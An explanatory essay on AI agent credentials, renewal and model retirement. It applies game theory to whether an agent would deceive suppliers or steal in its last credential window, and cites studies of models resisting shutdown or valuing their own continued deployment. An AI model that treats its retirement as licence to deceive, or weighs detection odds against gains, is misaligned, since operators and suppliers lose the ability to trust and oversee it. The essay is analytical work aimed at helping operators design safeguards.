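# The last credential renewal before an AI model is retired

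## Agent credentials, renewal and model retirement

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly sends requests to a large language model and acts on the answers through outside tools until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy goods. An organisation that lets an agent into its systems needs proof of which agent it is and what it may do. The usual proof is a credential, a cryptographic proof of identity or permissions that has an expiry time. Others check the credential before they deal with the agent.

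A company might use a purchasing agent that compares prices, orders from a few dozen suppliers and pays from a company account. Each of the agent's credentials lasts 24 hours, and the company's identity system checks the agent and issues a new one at nine every morning. In spring, the developer of the underlying model announces that the model will stop answering requests at nine in the morning on 1 July, and the company plans to switch to a newer model then. The credential issued at nine on 30 June is the last one the agent receives while running the old model.

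Frequent renewal may prevent misconduct, or it may only delay it until that final day, when the agent has no further renewal to lose. If it only delays misconduct, the company needs to know whether it can protect the final day by keeping the date confidential, cancelling the credential early, overlapping the credential with the replacement's, or attaching penalties that continue after the credential ends.

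The company in this example is the operator, which runs the agent and decides whether to renew its credential. The developer trains the model and decides when to withdraw it. At some firms the operator and developer are the same. The suppliers are relying parties, meaning that they accept the credential and deal with the agent because of it. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, normally with a date, and retirement is the moment it stops responding to requests. The successor is the model or agent that takes over the work. Defection means breaking the terms on which others trust the agent, either for its own gain or to advance its goal. An agent told to cut costs could defect without wanting money for itself, for example by promising a supplier large future orders that nobody at the company has approved.

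### What a credential contains and who checks it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The group works on how running programs, which engineers call workloads, prove their identity to one another. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) defines two formats, a certificate and a token. The token is a short piece of text that an identity server signs and issues. It must contain an identifier for the workload, an expiry time and a public key. Including the issuer's name is recommended, and a serial number for the token is optional.

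The public key makes a copied token less useful, because the agent's software must prove that it holds the matching private key whenever it presents the token. A thief who copies the token without the key can at best replay a captured proof, which typically remains valid for minutes.

The relying party verifies the token's signature against keys it has configured in advance for the operator's domain, checks that the token has not expired, and tests the proof. Conveniently, none of this requires a call to the issuer. But a relying party that never contacts the issuer will accept a token until it expires, so the expiry time matters a great deal.

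A credential's life can include four events: issue, renewal, expiry and revocation. Issue is the grant of a credential, which for a new agent normally happens at deployment. Renewal is the issue of a new credential to the same agent before or when the old one expires, usually after a check. Expiry is when a credential stops working because its set end time has arrived, and it requires no decision. Revocation is a decision to cancel a credential before that time, and it works only if the relying parties receive notice of it. The period from issue to expiry is the validity window.

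Refusing to renew a credential is much weaker than revoking it. Campbell and colleagues warn that existing credentials can still work until they expire, even after an operator stops issuing new ones or removes the workload, as long as the private key remains usable and no relying party rejects them sooner. If the company decides at ten in the morning never to renew the purchasing agent's credential, the current one is still valid for 23 hours. Those hours are part of the last window, the validity window after which this agent running this model will receive no further credential.

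### Why lifetimes are short

A separate IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), shows how to combine existing standards for agents instead of inventing new ones. Its six authors come from companies that include Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI. WIMSE has since adopted the draft and continues the work as draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS is short for agent identity management system). Internet-Drafts are working documents, so the group may still change the rules in the July 2026 text.

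That text recommends that agent credentials be short-lived and requires them to include an explicit expiry time, but it doesn't specify a number of hours. Campbell and colleagues suggest a lifetime for workload tokens in general, typically hours, and the token in their worked example lasts exactly one hour. The purchasing agent's 24 hours would be long by that standard.

Kasselman and colleagues also include a check each time a credential is issued or renewed. In this check, which they call a posture assessment, the identity system evaluates signals about the agent, its software, the environment it runs in and its current state before issuing a credential. The assessment can also affect which identifier the credential carries, what attributes it includes and how long it remains valid. They don't prescribe a method. An operator might use evidence from secure hardware, configuration data, the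 operator's own assertions, or measurements that show whether someone has altered the software, and might require several independent signals for a riskier deployment.

They justify short lifetimes by the risk of theft, since a stolen credential that expires within the hour is far less useful to a thief than one that works for a year. For the same reason, they say the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker could trick it into disclosing them. They add that short lifetimes let an operator allow credentials to lapse instead of relying on machinery to cancel them. The adversary they consider is an outsider who wants to impersonate the agent, and neither reason for short lifetimes concerns how the agent itself chooses to act.

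The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar position during 2026. In February, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and on whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task. They limited the planned project to agents inside enterprises and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. By August, NIST's Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo had firmer advice. In the blog post *Back to the Future*, they argue that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, that static, long-lived keys are a poor substitute, and that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

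Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up orphaned credentials to gain more access. To prevent this, they recommend narrow permissions and careful management of credentials across the enterprise, but they do not propose disciplining the agent with the threat of non-renewal.

### Renewal as repeated probation

An expiry rule designed to guard against theft can also change the incentives of the agent that holds the credential. The operator can refuse each renewal. If that decision depends on how the agent has behaved since the previous check, the agent is on a kind of repeated probation, in which passing one check extends its access only until the next. A 24-hour credential gives the operator 365 chances a year to refuse, compared with one for a credential that lasts a year.

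Whether renewal disciplines an agent depends on what the check examines. The posture signals that Kasselman and colleagues list mostly concern what the agent is and where it runs. An agent that had misled suppliers all day could pass such a check, because its software would be intact and it would be running on the right machine. For renewal to work as probation, the operator has to consider the agent's conduct as well, using evidence such as audit logs, complaints from suppliers and odd patterns of spending.

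The draft leaves room for putting agents on probation. It requires durable audit logs and enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour after the fact, and its list of possible signals is open-ended. Jeff Lombardo, a co-author, came closer to the idea at a working-group meeting in June. According to the minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), he described audits that could lead the operator to revoke an agent's credentials and evaluate it again before issuing new ones. How often operators renew credentials this way is unclear. The draft describes renewal as an automatic refresh, and a refresh that checks only software and location will keep renewing a misbehaving agent's credentials.

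Many agents also never reach a renewal. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article on the thinking behind the draft, most agent instances (individual running copies) last seconds or minutes, and only some last hours or days. A copy that runs for three minutes on a 24-hour credential finishes before renewal is due. The operator can still renew or refuse the identifier that many copies use, but the threat of refusal can influence a given copy only if its choices take account of what happens to later copies.

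Sharing an identifier also creates a problem for the operator. Campbell and colleagues note that when several instances use the same identifier, it cannot by itself distinguish them for auditing. An operator that refused renewal because of one instance's misconduct would punish them all. Probation is therefore most likely to work with a long-running agent that has its own identifier, such as the purchasing agent.

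### The agent keeps its identifier when the model changes

The credential belongs to the agent that calls the model, not to the model being retired. People can confuse the two because they often call the whole system by the model's name. Kasselman and colleagues define the agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model and a set of tools. The model is outside that workload, and the agent may have to authenticate itself to the model just as it does to a database. Each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays stable for the lifetime of the workload identity. None of the fields that Campbell and colleagues require in a token identifies the model.

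An operator can therefore replace the model and keep the identifier. On 1 July the purchasing agent has the same identifier, permissions and order history with its suppliers as on 30 June, so nothing has ended from their side, but a different model makes its decisions. The company could add the model's version to the credential, since Kasselman and colleagues allow extra attributes. But Campbell and colleagues' rules require recipients to ignore fields they do not understand, so a supplier would notice the change only if it had already set up its systems to read that field.

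The company could instead shut the agent down with its model, or give the successor a new identifier and let the old one lapse. The developer may also withdraw the model between renewals. If it did so at noon instead of nine, and the company had renewed the credential that morning, the new model could work for 21 hours on a credential that the identity system had issued after checking the old configuration.

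Incentives depend on the pairing of agent and model, because the model makes the choices. The company may keep renewing the identifier for years after June, but whether the old model has any stake in those years depends on what it pursues. A model whose behaviour aims at keeping the company well supplied, now and later, has something to lose if suppliers catch it in a lie and block the identifier, because its successor will have to work under the same one. A model that aims only at its own continued operation, or at a good score on today's orders, has no such stake. An operator usually cannot tell which kind it has, which is a good reason to count the last window from the model's retirement even when the identifier remains in use.

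Some participants in the standards work object to calling every agent a workload. At the IETF meeting in July 2026, one opposed the agent draft, saying it conflated definitions, and another doubted that an agent with only a client name and a secret counts as a workload. The objection affects which agents the draft's rules fit, but not the distinction between agent and model. A developer can switch off a model without changing the program that calls it, whether or not that program counts as a workload.

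### Repeated games and the last period

Game theorists study arrangements like daily renewal as repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other many times and each can respond to what the other did before. Someone who would gain by cheating once may still have good reason not to, because the other side can stop dealing with them. For example, a shopkeeper with regular customers risks more by short-changing them than a stallholder at a one-day fair does.

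Under daily renewal, an agent loses its continuation value, which is what it expects to gain from renewal, if the operator catches it misbehaving and refuses to renew its credentials. For the purchasing agent, this might be several more months of work towards whatever goal its training and instructions have given it. "Expects" here means only that the model's choices change with the prospect of renewal, and assumes nothing about feelings. Only observation can establish whether the choices do change.

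Suppose a false promise to a supplier would advance the agent's goal as much as two ordinary days of work, but the next morning's check would certainly expose it. With three months of renewals ahead, the agent would give up about ninety days to gain two. On 30 June, it would lose no renewals by making the same promise, because none are left. This is the last-period problem, in which a threat to withhold future dealings has no force in a round that both sides know is the last.

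A known end date can affect an agent's behaviour before that date arrives. The agent stays honest on 29 June partly because of what it expects to happen afterwards, and the less that depends on its good conduct, the weaker the restraint. Unravelling is the spread of defection from a known last period back to earlier ones, because once defection is expected in one period, good conduct in the period before it no longer brings a future benefit.

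The agent may also be unsure of its retirement date. Its retirement hazard is the probability it assigns to the next renewal not coming even if it behaves. An agent that knew nothing of the company's plans might put that probability close to zero every morning, including 30 June. But developers usually publish retirement dates in advance, and an agent that had read the notice could put it close to one that morning.

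## Why the last window gives no reason to behave

The case for expecting misconduct on 30 June depends on three premises: the purchasing agent gains from defecting, only the loss of renewal deters it, and it has no renewal to lose in the last window. If all three are true, the agent defects that day. Any of them could be false, and the first is the least certain because it is often unclear whose gain matters.

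Economists made this argument about people and firms long before anyone applied it to software. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) studies agreements that no court or other outsider enforces. Each party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applies a similar comparison to firms whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy. A firm keeps its promises only if cheating would cost it future profits worth more than the one-time gain.

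Klein and Leffler also describe the last-period problem, which arises when a firm and its customers know in advance which period of production will be its last. In that period, the firm will supply the lowest quality it can get away with, however high the price. An operator has the same problem on 30 June, because making renewal more attractive cannot influence an agent that will not receive one.

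### The compliance condition

We can make the comparison exact with a small model. Each validity window is worth u to an agent that complies, measured in whatever the agent pursues. Defecting adds a one-time gain g. The check at the end of the window catches the defection with probability q, and the operator then permanently refuses renewal. A benefit of 1 in the next window is worth β to the agent today, where β is slightly below 1. V is the agent's continuation value, meaning the value of the next window and any later ones, measured at the start of the next window.

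An agent that complies receives u now and V in the next window, for a total of u + βV. An agent that defects receives u + g now but reaches the next window only if the check misses the defection, for a total of u + g + (1 − q)βV. Complying is at least as good when

g ≤ qβV.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from defecting. For the purchasing agent, let u = 1 for each daily window, g = 10, q = 0.9 and β = 0.99, so the false promise is worth ten ordinary days of work. With no known end date, V = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.99 × 100 = 89.1, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the agent complies. It would still comply if the check caught only slightly more than one defection in ten.

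In the last window V is 0, so defection has an expected loss of 0 and any gain is enough to make it worthwhile. Better detection doesn't change this. Even if a check catches every defection, the only penalty is refusal of a renewal that would not have happened anyway.

The base example assumes that an agent loses everything when the operator refuses to renew. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) shows why this assumption matters. In its model, an employer has some chance of catching workers who shirk, and fires those it catches. A worker makes an effort only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by how much worse off the worker would be unemployed, is at least as large as the cost of the effort. If a fired worker could immediately find an equally good job, the threat of dismissal would not deter shirking.

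An AI agent may also get a new position after its operator refuses renewal. Suppose the operator refuses to renew the purchasing agent's identifier but starts the same model under a new one that afternoon, and the agent values the new position at 95. The agent then loses only 5 from a refusal, and its expected loss from defecting falls to 0.9 × 0.99 × 5, or about 4.5. It would therefore defect for a gain of 10 in any window, even with retirement years away.

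The gain may also change over time. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that chooses in each period between honest service and a one-off theft, after which it restarts with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The model has no last period. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which increases both the future income it would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal now. Under some conditions the amount it could steal increases more, so the temptation to cheat grows with the agent's reputation. An operator that raises an agent's spending limit after every clean month could therefore make g largest in June, just as V approaches zero.

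### What shorter windows change

Klein and Leffler note that cheating is less of a problem when customers buy more often. Whether renewing credentials more often has the same effect depends on how the agent gains from misconduct.

More frequent renewal reduces gains that build up over time, but not the gain from a single large theft. Suppose the purchasing agent overcharges the company's own departments for what it buys, which earns it 1 unit a day until a check exposes it. It gains 90 units before the next check under a 90-day credential, but only 1 under a one-day credential. By contrast, emptying the company account takes one payment, so the agent gains as much from it under either credential.

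The following table applies the base example to both kinds of gain. With daily discounting, the 90 units from overcharging are worth 59.5. Each check is assumed to catch misconduct with probability 0.9.

| | 90-day window | One-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, no end in sight | 36.4 | 89.1 |
| Expected loss, last window | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from overcharging by 1 a day | 59.5 | 1 |
| Gain from a single theft of 10 | 10 | 10 |
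| Gain from a single theft of 100 | 100 | 100 |

While the agent has a long future, switching from 90-day to daily credentials stops the overcharging, because the gain falls from above the expected loss to far below it. The theft of 100 is profitable with either credential length. In the last window, every kind of misconduct is profitable. A one-day window limits the overcharging to 1 unit but doesn't limit theft, so the operator would need another control, such as a cap on each payment.

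The expected loss is higher with daily credentials only because the check comes sooner. An agent that defects at the start of a 90-day window keeps its access for 90 days before the operator refuses renewal, so it discounts the loss more. V is 100 in both cases because each 90-day window is worth more than a one-day window, but the agent receives fewer of them, and the two effects cancel exactly.

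Continuation value therefore depends on how much working life the agent has left, not on how many credentials the operator splits it into. If 90 days of compliant work remain after the current window, V is 59.5 whether the operator issues 90 more credentials or one. (Backward induction, reasoning from the last period to earlier ones, casts doubt on whether the agent would comply for all 90 days.) If no days remain, V is zero. Hourly renewal would give the operator 24 times as many chances to refuse as daily renewal, but would raise the expected loss only from 89.1 to just under 90.

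When gains build up over time, people can cooperate much more if the intervals between their decisions are short. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students for 60-second rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Payoffs built up during the round, and everyone knew when it would end. Mutual cooperation almost disappeared when players made a single choice for the whole round, settled at about 30% when the round had eight steps, and approached 80% when players could switch at any moment.

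Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from two to 60, and cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the steps became shorter. The total at stake in a round stayed the same, but shorter steps reduced the amount a player could gain by defecting before the other could respond, just as a shorter window reduces the gain from overcharging. The experiment does not show that shorter windows would also reduce the gain from theft, because no player could take a large sum in a single step.

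Shorter windows can also make checks less accurate. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) analyses partners who observe each other's conduct imperfectly. If monitoring were perfect, shortening the period over which the partners fix their actions would help cooperation, just as a lower interest rate does. When monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is low, shortening that period reduces the scope for cooperation, and so does reporting information sooner.

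A daily check of the purchasing agent can use only one day's evidence, and a misled supplier may not complain for weeks. If the check caught only 5% of false promises, the expected loss from defecting would be 0.05 × 0.99 × 100, or about 5, so the agent would defect for a gain of 10. An operator could refuse renewal on weaker evidence, but it would then reject some honest agents. Wrongly refusing 1% of honest agents each day would halve V, from 100 to about 50, because an agent that expects to lose its credential anyway has less to protect. Late complaints can still count at a later renewal, but a complaint about 30 June will arrive after the old model has stopped working.

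### Whose incentives count

The compliance condition treats "the agent" as a single player that makes choices and bears the consequences. In practice, the software that holds the credential, the company that operates it and the model that makes its decisions may each have a different stake in renewal.

The agent software has no goals of its own. Refusing it a credential removes its access, which is useful protection, but the threat of refusal deters misconduct only if whoever chooses the software's actions has a stake in that access.

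Sometimes the operator decides whether to deceive. If the company instructs its agent to promise suppliers orders that the company never intends to place, the company gains from the deception. Renewal does not discipline the company, because the company controls it. Suppliers can, by refusing to deal with the company, which will still have an interest in their trust long after 1 July. The model's last window is therefore not the company's last period, so the argument gives no reason to expect the company to behave worse on 30 June than on any other day.

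That protection depends on suppliers knowing which company is behind the agent. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, which is its lasting entry in a technical registry, from its economic identity, which ties it to someone who bears the consequences. They note that ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, provides only a protocol identity. A controller whom nobody can identify can abandon an agent with a bad reputation and register another, so it can choose any window to be the last one under a given name.

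In the ordinary case the model chooses how to act, and what it stands to gain or lose depends on what it pursues. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes several motivations that training might produce. A model might seek a high score on the current episode (the set of actions that share one reward). Or it might seek to remain deployed, even if this means giving up reward now. According to the essay, these are idealised types, and real models will probably be less clear-cut.

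Only the model that wants to remain deployed fits the argument well. It has a reason to behave while renewals continue, and retirement removes that reason. For a model that cares only about the current episode, V is always zero, so renewal never gave it a reason to behave. If it was honest before the last renewal, something else kept it honest, and that may still be there afterward. However, a model that treated its whole deployment as one episode would have a stake in being renewed.

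Even a model that cares about its own future may not regard retirement as the end of that future. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights (the numbers that training produces), the running process, the model family, the current goal or a set of preferences. The training text described only what the model was and when it would cease to exist, and contained no wishes or instructions to protect anything.

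The researchers then presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to end one of those things and keep the rest. Models trained to identify with their running process rejected its termination 52 percentage points more often than the untrained versions. The increase was 45 points for weights, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to ending the other things mostly stayed the same or fell. Models that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of responses when an identical copy would take over, but only 18% when the replacement was unrelated.

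Hao and Ho's results suggest that the same date could mean different things to different models. A model that identified with its running process might face its last window at every restart, months before retirement. A model that identified with its family might still have a stake in the suppliers' trust after 1 July if the company's next model came from the same series. One that identified with its weights might not count retirement as an end if the developer kept the weights in storage. But the experiment measured choices in short written scenarios and did not test whether models with these self-concepts would cheat before a real retirement.

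Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, found that the wording of a prompt can change what a model treats as its future. They placed three commercial models in a simulated economy where each earned credits to pay its running costs and shut down if it ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted shutdown when this gave 10,000 extra credits to another model that the prompt called its "continuation". It almost never did so when the prompt called the other model a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. They warn that repeated dealings may be a weak basis for cooperation if models attach no particular importance to the reputation of their future continuations. Renewal relies on repeated dealings, because an agent must give up a gain today so that a later window can go ahead.

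### When something other than renewal deters the agent

Klein and Leffler assume that managers maximise wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake. The argument about the last window needs the same assumption. If the agent instead loses c whenever it breaks its terms, whether or not anyone finds out, it complies when g ≤ c + qβV. In the last window this becomes g ≤ c, so an agent with c = 10 would refuse the false promise on 30 June just as it did in March. It would still take a gain of 11, which it would have refused while renewals continued.

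Perrault and Wilder looked for this difference by running two versions of the simulation. A model's choices stayed private in one, while in the other future partners could see its record, so generosity could bring later benefits. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gave more to others when their records were public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was already generous to nearly every partner in private, and making its record public hardly changed its choices.

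In that setting, Fable seemed to behave like an agent with a high c, while some of Sol's and GLM's good conduct depended on having a future. The last-window argument therefore applies more directly to Sol and GLM, though both also showed some generosity that did not depend on publicity. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' dispositions in this area are not very stable and can change dramatically with framing. An operator could not safely infer from these results that Fable would behave well on its last day as a purchasing agent.

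Operators also have sanctions other than refusing renewal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several for agents that collude, including penalising them in the reward signal, selecting them less often for valuable transactions, restricting their access to other agents, and rejecting an output so that the agent has to produce another under stricter rules. The prospect of being selected less often stops deterring an agent in the last window for the same reason that non-renewal does. Rejecting an output works immediately because it stops the agent from collecting the gain. Penalties during earlier training have already shaped the model, and their effect on its behaviour does not depend on another renewal.

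An agent with no reason to behave will not necessarily misbehave. The compliance condition describes an agent that compares gains and losses and chooses the option with the better total. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs reputation penalties for AI agents in online marketplaces, describes a language model as sensitive to its prompt and "not the rational best-responder the theory presumes". A penalty that would deter a calculating agent may therefore not change a language model's behaviour, and removing the penalty may not change it either. If the purchasing agent's choices never responded to the prospect of renewal, losing that prospect on 30 June would give it no new reason to cheat.

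## Whether misconduct stays in the last window or spreads to earlier ones

Suppose the purchasing agent responds to the prospect of renewal, and so defects on 30 June, when that prospect is gone. It may still behave on 29 June, leaving the company one bad day to guard against for each model it retires. Or its misconduct may spread back from 30 June through the spring, so that daily renewal achieves nothing once everyone knows the retirement date. Which happens depends mostly on how often the morning check catches a lie and on how suppliers react as the date approaches.

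### Backward induction

Backward induction means working out the last decision first, then using the answer to work out the decision before it, and so on to the beginning. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, state the argument for two players who know how many rounds they will play. In each round both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns more than 1, and the cooperator loses something. The argument then runs as follows:

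1. In the final round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round in which to suffer for it. Both players defect.
2. In the round before, both players know that the final round will end in mutual defection anyway. Nothing they do now can change that, so only the current round's payoff matters, and both defect again.
3. The same reasoning applies to the round before that, and to every earlier one.

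Over 100 rounds, two players who reason this way earn nothing, while two who cooperated throughout would earn 100 each. The argument depends mostly on step 2. A player cannot threaten to defect in the final round as a punishment, because both players will defect in that round anyway.

The economist Reinhard Selten devised a game closer to the purchasing agent's situation, because one long-lived party deals with a series of others who can all see its record. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the rules. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one town after another. A competitor that stays out earns 1, and the store earns 5. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market, in which case both earn 2, or start a price war, in which case both earn 0.

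In the twentieth town the store does better by sharing, so the competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would not change that, so the store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies in every town back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the store earns 40 instead of the 100 it would earn if everyone stayed out. Most people would expect the store to fight early to scare off later competitors, at least until near the end, which is why Selten called the result a paradox.

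### A fixed renewal rule limits the spread

The company's identity system renews the credential each morning unless the check has caught misconduct. It follows this rule on 30 June too, even though the company could work out that a calculating agent will cheat that day. An agent with a clean record therefore gets a last window worth having, and an agent caught on 29 June loses it. Step 2 of the argument fails because what happens in the final period depends on earlier conduct.

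Rosenthal argues that a player in a game like the chain store's should treat it as a one-person decision problem and assign probabilities to what the others will do. This departed from standard theory for games where the others are people with their own plans. But it is an accurate description when the other player is an identity system that follows a fixed rule, and the probability is then the check's detection rate.

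The base example from the compliance condition (u = 1, g = 10, q = 0.9 and β = 0.99) can show how far misconduct spreads.

| Day | Value of being renewed the next morning | Expected loss from defecting | Agent's choice | Value of reaching this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 0 | 0 | Defect | 11 |
| 29 June | 11 | 9.80 | Defect | 12.09 |
| 28 June | 12.09 | 10.77 | Comply | 12.97 |
| 27 June | 12.97 | 11.55 | Comply | 13.84 |

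On 30 June the agent has nothing to lose, so it takes the ordinary 1 and the extra 10, which makes reaching the last window worth 11. On 29 June the expected loss from a false promise is 0.9 × 0.99 × 11, or 9.80. This is just under the gain of 10, so the agent defects then too. Reaching 29 June is worth 12.09: 11 that day, plus a one-in-ten chance of escaping the check and getting another 11 the next day. On 28 June the expected loss is 10.77, above the gain of 10, so the agent complies. It also complies on every earlier day, because each extra day of ordinary work ahead gives it more to lose.

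The agent stays honest on 28 June largely because of the prospect of cheating later. Its dishonesty on 29 and 30 June does less damage than two certain lies would, because nine times in ten the check catches the first lie and the agent never reaches 30 June. The company should therefore expect 1.1 false promises on average.

If the check caught 95% of false promises, the expected loss on 29 June would be 0.95 × 0.99 × 11, or 10.35, and the agent would defect only on 30 June. In general, defection stays in the last window when g ≤ qβ(u + g) and can spread to earlier windows when detection is weaker. In this example, keeping it in the last window requires a detection rate of about 92%.

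| Share of false promises caught | Days on which the agent would defect |
|---|---|
| 95% | 30 June |
| 90% | 29 and 30 June |
| 50% | 27 to 30 June |
| 20% | 17 to 30 June |
| 10% | Every day |

In the last row, where detection is 10%, the expected loss is only 9.9 even without an end date, so the agent would have defected all along. As long as the gain, the value of a day's work and the detection rate stay the same, a known end date can make the agent defect in every window only if it would have defected without one. A larger gain doesn't change this much, because it also makes the last window more valuable. With a gain of 50 and 90% detection, the agent would defect on the last three days.

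These counts are numbers of windows, so shorter windows can shrink the dangerous period. If the company renewed hourly, spread the same value of work over the hours and still caught 90% of false promises at each check, the agent would defect only in the last three hours instead of the last two days. It is doubtful that hourly checks would still catch 90%, since each would have less evidence.

### What happens when relying parties withdraw

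Telser's condition for stopping applies to suppliers as well as to the agent, and suppliers do not follow the company's renewal rule. If every supplier has read the retirement notice and expects the agent to make false promises on 30 June, they will refuse its orders that day, and its last credential will be useless even though it is still valid.

The agent then has nothing to lose on 29 June either. In the example, the next day was worth 11 to it and is now worth 0, so any gain from lying is enough. Suppliers who foresee this also refuse orders on 29 June, which makes 28 June the effective last window. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first day on which everyone knew the date. Better detection no longer helps, because a failed check can only take away later windows, which the suppliers have already made worthless. The company could in principle lose months of ordinary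 trade because suppliers took a sensible precaution against misconduct on the last day.

That outcome requires suppliers to know the retirement date, be confident that the agent is a calculating one, and expect other suppliers to reason the same way. Many wouldn't even know which model the agent was running, since the standard token doesn't have to identify it.

Suppliers could also respond more mildly than by refusing to sell. They could keep selling to the agent at list price and ignore anything it says about future orders. The agent would then earn its ordinary 1 a day and gain nothing from a false promise. Under this policy, 30 June is worth 1, the last two days together are worth 1.99, and the last 12 days are worth 11.36. On 18 June, with those 12 days ahead, the expected loss from a lie is 0.9 × 0.99 × 11.36, or 10.12, which is more than the gain of 10. Suppliers could therefore trust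 the agent's promises through 18 June and ignore them from 19 June on. Unravelling stops because the agent still has useful work to lose, which it would not have if suppliers refused to sell to it at all.

Hauk (1999), in *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, had laboratory participants play several prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length at the same time. They cooperated more when they could choose whether to play. Losing a partner is a penalty, and people who can impose it on a cheat may not feel the need to leave an honest partner early.

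The company itself could also cause unravelling. If it refused to renew the credential on 30 June because it expected trouble that day, and the agent knew this in advance, 29 June would become the last window. The spread in the worked example stays limited only if the company follows its rule even when it expects to regret the final renewal.

### Doubt about who the other player is

Backward induction also assumes that each player is certain how the other will reason. Kreps and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly. In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

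This small chance changes how a calculating player behaves. If it defects in a round where tit-for-tat would have cooperated, it reveals that it is not playing tit-for-tat, and both sides defect for the rest of the game. If it copies tit-for-tat, its partner still cannot tell which kind of player it is and has a reason to keep cooperating. Early in a long game, that continued cooperation is worth more than the gain from defecting once.

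Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and the probability of tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game. Suppose a defector earns 1.5 against a cooperator, who loses 1, and the probability of tit-for-tat is 10%. If we set aside equilibria (stable combinations of strategies) that another equilibrium would improve on, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, at least the first 927 are cooperative. The number of cooperative rounds is probably higher, because Kreps and colleagues describe their limits as loose.

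Both players defect in every round if the only uncertainty is about what one of them earns per round and everyone knows that the other is an ordinary calculating player. If there is doubt about both players' payoffs, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

A supplier has an easier decision than a player in the prisoner's dilemma, because it only chooses whether to accept an order and isn't tempted to cheat. Uncertainty about whether the agent is honest can therefore be enough to keep the supplier trading. If it earns 1 from an honest order and loses 3 on a false promise, it should still accept orders on 30 June, the last day, when it thinks the agent is more than 75% likely to be honest. There is some support for such a belief, since Perrault and Wilder found one model whose generosity hardly depended on whether anyone would see its record. Once enough suppliers are willing to trade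 on the last day, a calculating agent has a reason to protect its record the day before.

Doubts can also grow as players reason backwards. Rosenthal describes a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue, and in which every standard equilibrium has the first player stopping at once. He then assumes that players usually make the better choice, but do so less reliably when little depends on it. The last player to move picks the better option with probability 90%. The 10% chance of the worse option makes continuing more attractive to the previous player, who stops with probability only 78%. The effect builds with each step back, and continuing becomes certain well before the reasoning reaches the first move. He suggests that the chain store would keep most competitors out for the same reason, though he doesn't offer a general method for choosing the probabilities.

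Players may be unsure when the game will end, as well as whom they face. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible.

### When the last round can end in more than one way

Cooperation unravels in the repeated prisoner's dilemma partly because a single round has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. Many other games have several. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) shows that, under weak conditions, almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can be the average result of an equilibrium if a repeated game with a known end is long enough. The main condition is that every player does better in one equilibrium of the single round than in another. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*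 (Smith, 1995) later established exactly when such results hold.

When the last round has both a good and a bad equilibrium, players can agree to finish with the good one if everyone has behaved and the bad one if someone has not. The threat of the bad ending is believable because neither ending requires anyone to act against their own interest at the time.

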